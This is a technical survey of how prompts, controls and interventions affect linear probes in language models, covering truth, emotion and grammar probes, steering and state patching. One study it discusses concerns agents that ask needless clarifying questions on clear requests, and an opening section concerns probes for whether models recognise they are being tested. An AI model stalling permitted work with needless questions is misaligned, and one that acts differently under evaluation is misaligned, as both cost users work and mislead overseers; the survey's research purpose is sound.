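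These numbers come from four models of one family and do not transfer well to other families. For OLMo-2, differences between the models accounted for 13.1% of the variance, and the coefficient was 0.263 for a single pair and would reach 0.80 with ten. In all three families, however, differences in how the models responded to framings accounted for more variance than differences between the models.

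Descriptions of the method also leave choices other than wording open. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fit a published description but differed in details such as which layers count and how the file marks line breaks. When he included them in the analysis, the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source.

### A direction without content

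Averaging over prompts makes a score more reliable, but the score may still measure the wrong thing. Of the 400 texts, those labelled as tests are artificial multiple-choice questions, and those labelled as real use are requests from actual users. Logistic regression on word counts separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. A direction related to the format of the text could therefore score well even if it had nothing to do with evaluation.

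Noël tested this on the directions that Manek had released. Manek built each direction from 204 questions, using pairs of hidden states a and b that differed in the answer letter, and averaged the differences. Noël gave each difference a random sign before averaging:

d(s) = (1/n) Σ s_i (a_i − b_i), where each s_i is +1 or −1 at random

This keeps the same questions, hidden states and procedure but removes the meaning of the contrast, much as control tasks do by assigning random labels. Across eight cases (four models with two prompt formats each), the resulting directions reached 70% to 116% of the published score. In two of the eight, the meaningless directions did better on average than the real one.

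Part of the reason is that the score takes the best layer and ignores the sign of the direction, so chance differences between the two groups of texts can only raise it. The score expected by chance is therefore well above zero, and each study has to estimate it with its own data and settings. None of Manek's four models scored two standard deviations above the random directions with both prompt formats. One model did so with one format, and two others did so with the other.

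This doesn't show that the models fail to recognise tests, and Noël does not claim it does. When he applied a weaker check, correcting for the choice of the best layer, Chaudhary and colleagues' correlation fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. He could not run the random-sign check on their study because he would have needed their original prompts and models of up to 70 billion parameters.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses a more carefully constructed probe, but some of these doubts still apply. The probe comes from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair are matched in style, length and topic, and differ only in whether the wording suggests a test or ordinary use. According to the paper, such a probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features. Matching does remove differences in topic and length, but another 16 pairs that suggest a test in other ways might give a different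 direction.

### What carries over to yes-or-no questions

Noël's prompts announce a situation rather than ask a yes-or-no question, which affects how far his numbers apply to a prompted probe. In his experiment, the framing distinguishes the two groups of hidden states, so the direction picks up everything that differs between, say, a supervised trial and a private chat. A prompted probe for violence adds the same question to every passage, so the wording alone cannot separate violent passages from peaceful ones. It can influence the direction only by changing how the model processes the passages. This effect is probably smaller, though Noël did not measure it.

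The problem of comparing models does carry over. If researchers ask five models one question and rank them by the AUROC of a prompted probe, they cannot tell whether the top model represents violence most clearly or merely responds best to that question. The same formula applies to this AUROC, to the accuracy of the models' answers and to Noël's score, though the variances probably differ between measures. In the logic study described earlier, changing the phrasing moved the threshold a good deal but left the ranking of the cases fairly stable.

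The effect of a shared question does not necessarily cancel out. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) used Zou and colleagues' method in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models* to find directions for emotions such as anger and fear. The method subtracts hidden states recorded under the same instruction from one another, which should remove the instruction's effect. But the accuracy of the directions in early layers still differed between instructions. These differences largely disappeared in later layers, where accuracy was high for most emotions.

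### Truth with and without a question

The most direct test for classification prompts compares probes on the same statements with and without a question. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes to separate true from false statements in four instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In one condition, the model processed only the statement, for example "The city of Paris is in France." In the other, the statement appeared between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". The probe used the hidden state of the final token in both conditions.

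For simple facts in Llama-3.1-8B, the two conditions gave almost orthogonal directions. For arithmetic and for statements that require counting, the directions also differed in the early and middle layers but became more similar in the last ones. Probes without the question were already almost perfect on simple facts from an early layer, so the question was not necessary there.

Probes with dissimilar directions can still use the same information. Suppose every true statement has the hidden state (1, 1) and every false one (−1, −1). A probe that uses only the first number is orthogonal to one that uses only the second, yet both classify every statement the same way. So Poulis and colleagues also trained probes on hidden states recorded without a question and tested them on hidden states recorded with one. AUROC dropped sharply at certain layers for simple facts and their negations, and it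 was consistently lower for counting tasks. It fell less for arithmetic.

The two prompts differ in several ways, and the controls help separate the effects of these differences. The table compares each prompt's direction with the one found for the bare statement.

| Before the statement | After the statement | Similarity to the direction without a question |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | Low, and near zero for simple facts |
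| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer." | Almost the same as with the colon |
| "Is the following correct?" | Nothing | High |
| "Read the following sentence." | "Answer:" | Low in most layers, but higher than with a question about truth |
| "Green table running bright." | "Answer:" | Low in most layers, but higher than with a question about truth |

The last token made little difference, because a colon and a full stop gave nearly the same direction. With the question but without "Answer" at the end, the direction was close to the one for the bare statement. Adding "Answer" changed the direction even after a meaningless sentence, but the change was largest when the prompt also contained the question.

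These results fit Tillman and Mossing's suggestion that a question helps by making the model gather what it has computed into the last token. The model may evaluate the statement in much the same way in both conditions, and convert the result into a form suitable for answering only at the cue. A probe at the cue might then be reading the answer the model is about to give. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' answers, so they cannot determine whether this is the case.

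Their other prompts provide a hint, however. One asked whether the statement was true or false. Another asked, "Are you able to evaluate the following statement according to its truthfulness?" The correct answer to that question, taken literally, is Yes for any statement, yet all the prompts with a question gave similar directions. If the models took this question literally, the probe could not have been relying on the next word, but the models' answers would be needed to tell whether they did.

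The question also changed how well probes worked on kinds of statement they were not trained on. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on factual statements without a question and 1.0 with one. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly without a question but reached 0.96 with one. The two irrelevant prefixes did not produce this improvement, so a question about truth seems to do more than add tokens or make the prompt sound like an instruction. In Gemma, the improvement appeared mainly in probes trained on counting tasks. None of the questions made probes trained on simple facts work well on statements that require counting through a longer list.

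The prompt can also change the effect of intervening on a model. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), pushing Gemma's hidden states along a truthfulness direction had an effect of 0.56 when the prompt included an instruction and 0.19 when it didn't. But the prompt without the instruction also used a different separator between question and answer, which may account for part of the drop. Poulis and colleagues avoid this problem in their controls by varying the parts of the prompt separately.

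### Probes that survive a change of format

Results for the base version of the same Llama model look more reassuring. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain true and false statements and applied them to questions with answers, including multiple-choice exam questions, trivia and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage supplied in the prompt. The probes transferred to all of them. On the exam questions, they had a higher AUROC in most cases than probes trained on questions from the same set. Putting wrong answers into the prompt's worked examples hardly affected the results, so the probes responded to the final answer rather than to the general correctness of the prompt.

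Differences in method may explain why these findings differ from those of Poulis and colleagues. In the tests by Bao and colleagues, the text already contained a candidate answer, and the probe judged whether it was correct. The model had just processed a claim, as it had when the probe was trained on plain statements. In the prompt that ends in "Answer:", the model has yet to respond. A probe trained on statements may therefore work on a completed question and answer but fail at the point where the model is about to reply. The training data also differed, since Bao and colleagues combined six topics and included negated statements, which leaves a probe fewer peculiarities of a single format to rely on. Poulis and colleagues also used a different version of the model, the instruction-tuned one.

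In some tests, they also counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is a low standard. In practice the benefit was moderate. Keeping only the trivia answers that a probe accepted raised accuracy from 55.3% to 64.1% but discarded about a fifth of the answers.

The result also depends on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B but worked on all six for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. This test varied the statements rather than the question, but it gives some reason to suspect that these directions are less fragile in larger models than in small ones.

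### How an instruction changes the layers

Prompts may also explain why studies disagree about where in a model a concept appears. One earlier study found emotions mainly in the early layers, and another in the middle layers. Maheswaran and Desarkar suspected that the prompts and datasets were responsible. They trained probes to recognise six emotions from the last token of prompts that had no instruction, a short question, a longer version of that question, or a question with two worked examples.

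The table shows the accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B on tweets and on short scenarios that a language model had written to evoke a particular emotion.

| Prompt | Tweets, first layer | Tweets, last layer | Scenarios, first layer | Scenarios, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Short question | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Longer question | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
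| Question with two examples | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.97 |

On tweets, the short question raised accuracy in the last layer by 25 percentage points. On the scenarios, where the emotion is much clearer, it barely changed accuracy in the last layer and reduced it in the first. The question can therefore seem essential or unnecessary depending on which dataset is tested.

Maheswaran and Desarkar attribute the pattern to next-token prediction. If the prompt asks for the emotion, information about it helps predict the next word, so the later layers preserve or strengthen it. Otherwise, those layers can replace it with something more useful. This explanation is plausible for the short question, but the longer question also asks for the emotion, and its results on tweets are almost the same as those with no instruction. Length cannot be the whole reason, because the prompt with worked examples is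 about as long and did much better.

The short question had its effect even though the prompt ends with the tweet and has no answer cue. In the study of truth, a question without a cue hardly changed the direction. These results don't contradict each other, because the first study measured accuracy and the second measured the angle between directions. But they do suggest that the importance of the cue depends on the task.

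### When no labels fix the concept

Labels limit how far a prompt can change what a probe learns. Without labels, a method may pick up a pattern that the prompt supplied. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues demonstrated this for CCS and two other methods that use no labels in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They proved that any way of dividing the questions into two groups can achieve the lowest possible CCS loss.

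They then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the methods no longer distinguished good reviews from bad ones better than chance, and often separated the prompts by which word had been added instead. When the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, the methods mostly recovered Alice's opinion. Logistic regression trained with labels worked well throughout.

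In a more realistic test than adding "Banana" to prompts, Farquhar and colleagues used three ordinary templates for questions that invite common misconceptions. Adding an instruction to interpret each question literally improved the methods' accuracy, most clearly for the two simpler methods. Without labels, there is no principled way to decide which of these templates elicits the model's knowledge.

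### A different computation or a measurement error

Defenders of prompted probes can reply that some of this variation should be expected, because the direction changes when the prompt changes what the model computes. A model asked whether a statement is correct has to judge its correctness, which it need not do when it only processes the statement. "Does the passage contain violence?" and "Is anyone injured in the passage?" also require different judgments, so a probe that gave the same result for both would be a poor instrument.

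The experiments by Poulis and colleagues support this reply best. Differently worded questions about truth gave similar directions, irrelevant sentences had a smaller effect, and only the questions about truth improved transfer between tasks. This is roughly what one would expect if the prompt's meaning mattered more than its wording. The emotion study supports the reply less well, because two versions of the same question gave accuracies of 0.79 and 0.56 on the same tweets.

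In Noël's study, it is harder to tell whether the differences between framings are measurement error. His slopes and directions were stable on new texts, so random error from the choice of texts cannot explain the differences, but a systematic error would also be stable. The model might also have good reason to represent the framings differently, since working through a user's task is a different situation from chatting privately with someone. Even so, researchers who report a single score for evaluation awareness must assume that the framing does not matter, and Noël's results show that it does.

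A better test would include several paraphrases of each question as well as questions with different meanings. If the computation causes the variation, directions should agree across paraphrases and differ across meanings. If directions differ as much between paraphrases as between meanings, the variation is measurement error for anyone studying the concept, even if it is reproducible. The same variance analysis could separate the effects of wording and meaning by treating paraphrases as a random sample of possible wordings and the questions as fixed.

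It would also help to check which passages the probes disagree on. For example, a question about violence and a question about injury should get different answers for a passage in which someone fires a gun and misses (violence without injury) or is hurt falling from a ladder (injury without violence). If two probes disagree mainly on passages like these, the questions probably led the model to make different judgments. If one probe rejects "Bob punches Joe" because its prompt says "Is there violence in this text?" instead of "Does the passage contain violence?", the meaning of the question can't explain the disagreement.

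Retraining a probe can change what it detects, as it did in Jayabahu's game. To use this test properly, researchers would therefore have to apply one fixed probe under both wordings as well as train a new probe for each. If only the retrained probes disagree, the model may have made the same judgment both times. If the fixed probe's results also change, researchers can check whether the model's own answers change on the same passages, as they should if the new wording led to a different judgment.

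## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can work under every wording of a question even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change a hidden state partway through the model's computation, let the remaining layers run, and compare the new answer with the original. They can remove the state's component along a direction, set that component to a new value, or replace the whole state with one from another prompt.

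Suppose the hidden state for "Bob punches Joe" is h = (4, 2), and a probe for violence has the direction v = (1, 0). The state's value along v is v·h = 4. Removing the component along v gives (0, 2). If peaceful passages typically have a value of −3 along v, changing the state's value to −3 gives (−3, 2). Replacing the whole state with the one for "Bob thanks Joe" might give (−3, 5), which also changes the second number.

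### Removing a direction

For a direction v of length 1, removal is

h′ = h − (v·h)v

Afterwards, v·h′ is zero for every passage, so a probe along v can no longer tell them apart. The test comes from *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020). It rests on the idea that if a model uses a property for a task, deleting the property should make it worse at the task. One removal is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the same property along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a probe, removed its directions, and trained another on what was left, repeating this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

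They applied this to the final hidden states of BERT, an older model that predicts words from the text on both sides. BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before any removal. This figure is high because the input in this test included the word itself.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
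| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Grammatical relation, 41 classes | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |

A probe could easily find where phrases start, but removing that information did no harm. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead, accuracy still fell by less than one percentage point. Probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with the damage from removing a property, though this result covers only six properties.

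The random directions are an essential control, because any deletion can harm a model. For parts of speech, removing random directions lowered BERT's score by about 4 points, while removing the property lowered it by 32. The comparison is much weaker for grammatical relations. BERT's states have 768 numbers, so removing any 738 directions destroys nearly all the information in them. Elazar and colleagues still count grammatical relations among the properties that BERT uses, but removing random directions would have caused most of the drop in score.

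Their other control checked whether the removal took out more than the property. They gave the correct label back to the model and retrained the part that follows. Word accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so in that case the removal had also deleted other information.

A positive result means that answers to a yes-or-no question change more after removing v than after removing comparable directions. Something along v then contributes to the answer, but it need not be violence. At the final layer, it could be the next word. If v points along u, the difference between the output weights for Yes and No, removing v makes the yes-no margin u·h zero for every prompt (ignoring some rescaling). A negative result means that the answer does not depend noticeably on v at this layer.

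Ding and Zhang, whose probes recovered causal directions that the models' answers missed, ran a removal test on Qwen2.5-7B. They used 30 pairs of questions that agree with common sense, where one question asks whether a causes b and the other whether b causes a. They took the direction along which the paired hidden states differed most, removed it at layer 27, and measured how different the model's next-word probabilities still were within each pair. The measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

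D = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

where p and q are the probabilities of the next word y under the two questions. D is zero if they are identical.

Removing the direction cut D by 96.3%. Removing a sham direction, which Ding and Zhang derived in the same way from questions about made-up things, cut D by 31.7%, and removing a random direction had almost no effect. They conclude that the model uses the original direction when it compares the paired questions.

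That conclusion is weaker than the percentages suggest. They chose the direction because the pairs differ along it, so removing it was likely to make the pairs more alike. The sham is also an odd control, because its questions swap cause and effect too. If the main direction represented causal direction in general, removing the sham should have had a similar effect. They also tried LEACE, which erases everything a linear classifier could use to predict a label, and it cut D by only 21.6%. So most of the difference that disappeared with the main direction probably did not encode the label their probe predicts. The test also used questions where common sense gives the right answer, not the ones the model gets wrong.

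Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested removal more directly, by its effect on the sign of the True-minus-False margin. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions falsely, as Long and colleagues had done, and used a sparse autoencoder to split its hidden state at layer 20 into 16,384 features. They ranked the features once by alignment with a truth probe and once by how strongly the margin responds to small changes in them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features.

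Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, and removing that many random features changed about 1%. The model still answered True or False every time, so the removals did not damage its ability to give a valid answer.

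Some of this advantage comes from how the features were selected, because the shared features are by definition ones to which the margin is sensitive. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the difference shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. Almost all the changed answers also went from True to False (86 in a set of 800 statements, against 4 from False to True). Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the features control the output. They probably do, but a general shift of the margins towards False would produce the same pattern, even if the features did not distinguish true statements from false ones.

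### Changing the value along a direction

To set the value along v to a chosen number a, one computes

h′ = h + (a − v·h)v

Removing the direction means setting a, the state's value along it, to 0. Raising and lowering a is a more specific test, because the two changes should push answers in opposite ways. If they do, the direction can control the answer. If the answers don't change, the shift may have been too small, or later layers may rely on something else. A fair control moves the state the same distance along a random direction or one found from unrelated data.

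Ding and Zhang applied this to the 80 questions that contradict common sense. They set the value at layer 27 to its average for commonsense questions, and accuracy rose from 0.500 to 0.512. The sham direction also gave 0.512. Going two standard deviations further gave 0.487. They call the result a "finite-power null" because, with 80 questions, they could not detect changes smaller than about ten percentage points.

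The change was also very small. The average value was 24.1 for these questions and 26.3 for commonsense ones, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Removing the direction had taken the value from about 26 to zero, nearly seven standard deviations. Removal may therefore have had its large effect partly because it put the hidden states far outside their normal range. Ding and Zhang argue that the results of removing sham and random directions rule this out. They would do so only if those removals moved the states about as far, which removing the same number of directions does not ensure.

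Accuracy is not a good measure here either, because they gave every question the same value although only about half should get a Yes. Even a change that fully controlled the answers would have corrected some and made others wrong. The number of Yes answers is more informative, and it rose only from 54 to 57 out of 80 under the strongest push.

The same intervention worked far better in *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, preprint, October 2026), which studies agents that ask unnecessary questions. The agent receives a request like "Ship the Sam draft now" and a list of three items, and must act on one item or ask a question. Every request appears with two lists, one that makes it clear and one that makes it ambiguous. Zavattari and colleagues screened 13 model families and kept the five that sometimes asked and sometimes acted when the request was clear. A fixed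 rule with access to the right item supplied the labels in place of a human supervisor.

Linear probes at the last prompt token predicted whether the agent would ask or act with an AUROC of at least 0.997 in every family. But on Qwen2.5-3B, a baseline using only the prompt's words and simple facts about the list, such as the position of the right item, reached 0.93 to 0.99. With greedy decoding, the same prompt always leads to the same answer, so a good description of the prompt can predict the answer. Zavattari and colleagues therefore write that "Decodability is not the finding" and base their claims on interventions.

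They took episodes in which the agent was about to ask an unnecessary question and changed the value along the probe's direction. One target was the average value for episodes in which the agent acted. The other, the extrapolated value, went further by the full distance between the two averages:

a = mean(act) + [mean(act) − mean(ask)]

If the averages were 5 for asking and 1 for acting, the targets would be 1 and −3. The table shows how often the agent switched from asking to acting. The researchers chose the layer and target on training episodes and tested them once on new episodes.

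| Model | Layer | Episodes | Average value | Extrapolated value | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 of 36 | 74 | 20% | 97% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21 of 26 | 76 | 12% | 83% | 0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 21 of 32 | 79 | 20% | 72% | 0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 22 of 40 | 81 | 16% | 95% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 22 of 40 | 24 | 75% | 100% | 0% |

These results are good evidence that the direction can control the choice. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote its full reply after the intervention, it acted on the right item 95% of the time, so the intervention had not just garbled the output.

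The zeros reported for the random control are weaker evidence than they appear. Zavattari and colleagues acknowledge that asking and acting have nearly the same average along a random direction, so the same procedure hardly changes the model's state. They also ran this control only with the average value as the target, so its zeros should be compared with the 12% to 75% results, not the 72% to 100% results.

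The other control was a "style" direction, found by telling the model always to ask or never to ask. With the average value as the target, the style direction switched 5 of 74 episodes on Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 15 for the probe's direction. On Gemma-2-2B it switched all 76, compared with 9 for the probe's direction. The probe's direction can therefore influence the choice without being its main cause.

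The experiment also does not separate the decision to ask or act from the choice of the next word. The agent's reply opens with a word for asking or a word for acting, and the intervention changes the state just before it, so the direction might contribute to the answer only by encoding that word.

### Copying a hidden state from another prompt

A researcher can also run the model on a second prompt, the donor, and put the donor's hidden state in place of the original one at the same layer:

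h(original prompt, layer l) ← h(donor prompt, layer l)

Copying a donor prompt's state into the original prompt doesn't require finding the right direction first. If the answer changes to the donor's, the copied state contains enough to change it, but it is unclear which part of the state was responsible. If the answer stays the same, the model may be using other tokens from the original prompt. Copying a prompt's state onto itself should change nothing, so doing this checks that the software works. Copying states from random donors shows how often an unrelated state changes the answer.

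Ding and Zhang took 42 questions that contradict common sense and that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly. For each, they copied the layer-27 state at the last prompt token from a commonsense question that the model had answered correctly. The two questions nearly always had the same type of causal structure.

| State placed in the original prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Its own | 0 of 42 |
| Its own plus the average difference between donors and originals | 8 of 42 (19.0%) |
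| From a random other question | 13 of 42 (31.0%) |
| From the matched commonsense question | 24 of 42 (57.1%) |

They infer that the full state carries enough item-specific information to correct more than half of the errors. However, they describe layer 27 as the model's last transformer block. Replacing the state there replaces every logit, so the first word of the answer must be the donor's, whatever the original question was. The 24 corrected answers would then be the cases where the donor's answer happened to be correct for the original question.

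(One of their other tables numbers the layers up to 28, so one more block may have followed. That would leave the model very little room to combine the donor's state with the original question.)

The numbers fit this explanation. Random guessing would correct 21 of 42 answers on average, and the 95% interval around 57.1% runs from 42.9% to 71.4%. The lower score for random donors could also arise without causal knowledge. In the main experiment, most of the same model's errors were answering Yes when No was correct, and random donors with the same bias towards Yes would repeat many of them. The information that is "specific to each item" could be just the word Yes or No.

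A better test would copy the state at an earlier layer and give the two prompts different answer codes, like those in Jayabahu's game. Suppose K means Yes in the donor prompt, L means Yes in the original, and the donor's verdict is Yes. The model should then write L if copying transfers the verdict, and K if copying transfers only the next word.

Han and colleagues found the same problem in written reasoning, where their probes had mostly tracked the candidate about to be mentioned. At layer 20 of Qwen3.5-4B's 32 layers, they replaced the state just before the model named one candidate with the state from just before it named another in the same reply. The model then named the other candidate in 70.0% of 397 cases. With a state from a random position in the reply, this happened in 8.6% of cases, and with random noise of the same size in 0.3%. A state from a different mention of the original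 candidate almost never changed the name.

These strong controls show that the effect depends on which candidate the donor state preceded. But Han and colleagues point out that success was largely expected, since the model was about to write the name. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without intervention. Han and colleagues do not conclude that the final answer is unaffected by the swapped state, because the experiment was exploratory and they had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as none. The model could also still attend to the rest of the puzzle after the swap, so it could still reach its original answer.

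### What a failed intervention leaves open

Han and colleagues had first tried to push the hidden states towards a chosen candidate, using the gradient of the probe's score to set the direction. The push was large, at 40% of the length of the state. Before interpreting the results, they tested the method at the point where the model is about to write its final answer, because a push towards a different candidate there should change the answer if the method works. It changed none of 400 answers. The same kind of push before earlier mentions changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases, so the software was having some effect.

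Under the rules they had set beforehand, this made the steering experiment uninterpretable, so they draw no conclusion about whether the imminent mention causes the decision. The check showed that steering could not change the answer even when the model was about to write it. An unchanged final answer after pushing the state before an early mention is therefore not evidence that the model had not decided yet, though without the check they might have reported it as such. They say they would need an intervention that uses realistic hidden states and passes such a check, with the threshold for a negligible effect fixed before the run.

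An intervention can also fail to change the model's answers when a decision is present and the method works, because the model may hold that decision in more than one place. Suppose the yes-no margin is the sum of two numbers in the hidden state, both 3 for violent passages and both −3 for peaceful ones. Removing the first number reduces the margins from 6 and −6 to 3 and −3, so every answer stays the same even though both numbers contribute to it.

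The layer and the size of the change also matter. On Qwen2.5-3B, Zavattari and colleagues switched 97% of episodes at layer 28, 23% at layer 24 and none at layer 20. A study that tested only layer 20 would have found no effect. With the smaller target value, the rate at layer 28 was 20%, an effect that a small sample could easily have missed.

A negative result is more informative when the same method has worked in a similar case. Zavattari and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether a request was ambiguous. In four of the five families, it classified requests as clear even when the agent was about to ask an unnecessary question. They then changed the value along this probe's direction in two of those families. Making a request look clearer removed at most 1 of 74 questions on Qwen2.5-3B and none of 76 on Gemma-2-2B. Making clear requests look ambiguous produced no new questions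 in one set of 13 episodes and one new question in another set of 12. They conclude that the model represents the request as clear but asks anyway, because the decision to ask does not depend on that representation.

Broken software is an unlikely explanation, since the same procedure did change the agents' choices along the other direction. But the test doesn't fully support the conclusion. With only 13 and 12 episodes, the true rates of new questions could be as high as 23% and 35%, and the model might use information about ambiguity that lies along another direction or acts at an earlier layer. These two models were also poorly suited to showing an effect, because they asked most of the time whether or not the request was ambiguous. Qwen2.5-3B asked about 84% of the time when the request was clear and about 93% when it was ambiguous, so ambiguity could have had only a small influence on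 its choice. Phi-4 would be a better model to test, since it asked about 36% of the time when the request was clear and nearly always when it was ambiguous.

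## Whether the answer to a question predicts unprompted behaviour

A hidden state that causes a model's answer to a question may have no effect without the question. For example, if a model answers Yes when asked whether "Bob punches Joe" contains violence, the state behind that answer may not affect how the model continues the story, so researchers need to test the continuation separately.

Grammar suits such a test because the unprompted behaviour is easy to measure. Researchers can add up the log probabilities of a sentence's tokens, as for the continuations of a reply, to find how likely the model is to write the sentence without asking it anything. They can then compare this likelihood with the model's answer about whether the sentence is grammatical.

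### Asking about a sentence and measuring its probability

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, made this comparison with six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. None was a chat model, because OpenAI did not release token probabilities for those. One of their pairs was "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The direct method computes the probability of each sentence and counts the pair as correct if the grammatical one is more probable. The other method asks, for each sentence separately, "Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?" and compares the probabilities of Yes and No. With invented numbers, the two measurements might look like this:

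| | Every child has studied. | Every child have studied. |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the sentence | −14.2 | −17.6 |
| Yes-no margin | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The direct method gets this pair right. With the yes-or-no question, both margins are positive, so the model answers Yes to both sentences and gets one of them wrong.

In one of the four tasks, the model judged the grammar of single sentences. In the others, it predicted the last word of a sentence, chose the more plausible of two endings ("The archer released the arrow" or "the interview"), or saw both sentences of a pair and picked the better one. Each task had three differently worded prompts. The direct method nearly always did best. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted last words better when it was instructed to.

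Some of the gap between the two methods on single sentences may come from a misplaced cut-off, as in the logic problems. The invented margins are in the right order, and a cut-off of 1.0 would make both answers correct. The direct method compares two sentences and so needs no cut-off, while the yes-or-no question depends on zero being the right one. When the model saw both sentences and chose between them, accuracy rose for every model that was above chance. But a misplaced cut-off can't explain the whole gap. Hu and Levy also correlated the size of the preference under the two methods, which does not depend on a cut-off, and the correlation weakened as the task and the prompt became less like predicting the next word.

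They conclude that a wrong answer to such a question is not good evidence that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge. The result also matters for predicting behaviour, because a model might accept "Every child have studied" when asked and still hardly ever write it.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, then asked which models this affects most. They borrowed the idea of task demands from developmental psychology, where a child may fail a test because it requires something besides the ability being tested. Infants of six to nine months, for example, look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can name it themselves. To answer a question about a sentence, a language model must also interpret the question and connect its answer to the right symbol.

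They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and measured the gap between an easier and a more demanding version of the same test. For accuracies, the gap is a difference in log odds:

demand gap = log [a / (1 − a)] − log [b / (1 − b)]

Here a is the accuracy with low demands and b the accuracy with high demands. A small model that scores 80% by direct measurement and 55% when asked would have a gap of 1.19, and a larger one that scores 82% and 75% would have a gap of 0.42. The gap shrank with model size for grammar, word prediction and analogies between number patterns, though not in every model family. On grammar, the Pythia and OLMo models stayed near chance at every size when asked. The gap also shrank during the training of one OLMo model, which was tested at ten checkpoints. Its direct word predictions soon stopped improving, while its answers to a question about the next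 word kept getting better.

Reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer were the exception, and they are instructive here. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. In a forced choice between the correct and the tempting answer, small models slightly preferred the correct one. Left to write freely, they strongly preferred to write something else altogether. A forced choice can thus reveal a preference between two answers when the model is unlikely to write either. (The asymmetry does not always run this way. Hu and Frank mention a study by West and colleagues in which models wrote better answers than they chose, perhaps because the wrong options were deliberately hard.)

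### A better classifier that is further from what the model writes

Comparing the probabilities of two sentences works as a test of grammar only when the sentences are nearly identical. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common mistake, yet people are more likely to produce it than a long, correct sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole. A model that has learned to imitate text should also give the incorrect sentence a higher probability. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, therefore looked for grammaticality in the hidden states of six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

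A linear probe was trained on 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, along with a copy of each damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. It learned to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the model's hidden state at the last token, without the model being asked a question. The probe was then tested on examples compiled by linguists, which contain much subtler errors. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B.

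| Test | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, sentences in matched pairs (accuracy) | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| BLiMP, all sentences together (AUROC) | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| CoLA, unpaired sentences (AUROC) | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The probe also worked to some extent in languages it was not trained on. With Gemma-2-9B, its AUROC on Swedish was 0.83, against 0.66 for sentence probability, so it probably had not just learned which English words look out of place. On pairs that differ only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", it did worse than sentence probability, as a probe for grammar should.

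In an appendix, Wang and colleagues compare the probe with the models' own answers to a yes-or-no question asked after worked examples. The probe was more accurate on every dataset and for every model. The comparison puts the answers at a disadvantage, because these are base models and the smallest two may not have learned much from the examples.

The probe classifies grammaticality better than sentence probability does, but its scores are only loosely related to what the model would write. Their rank correlation with sentence probability, which is by definition how likely the model is to write the sentence, ranged from 0.09 to 0.47 depending on the model and dataset, with most values between 0.2 and 0.4. A loose relation would be expected even if the model used grammar all the time, because sentence probability also depends on rare words and unusual topics. Wang and colleagues did not intervene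 on the hidden states, so their results do not show whether the direction they found helps to choose the next word.

### Writing an answer and then judging it

Outside grammar, the simplest way to compare a model's judgment with its writing is to have it answer a question and later ask it whether that answer is correct. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) introduces its measure with an example from September 2023, in which ChatGPT gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8 but answered False when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. The same model is the generator when it writes an answer and the validator when it judges one.

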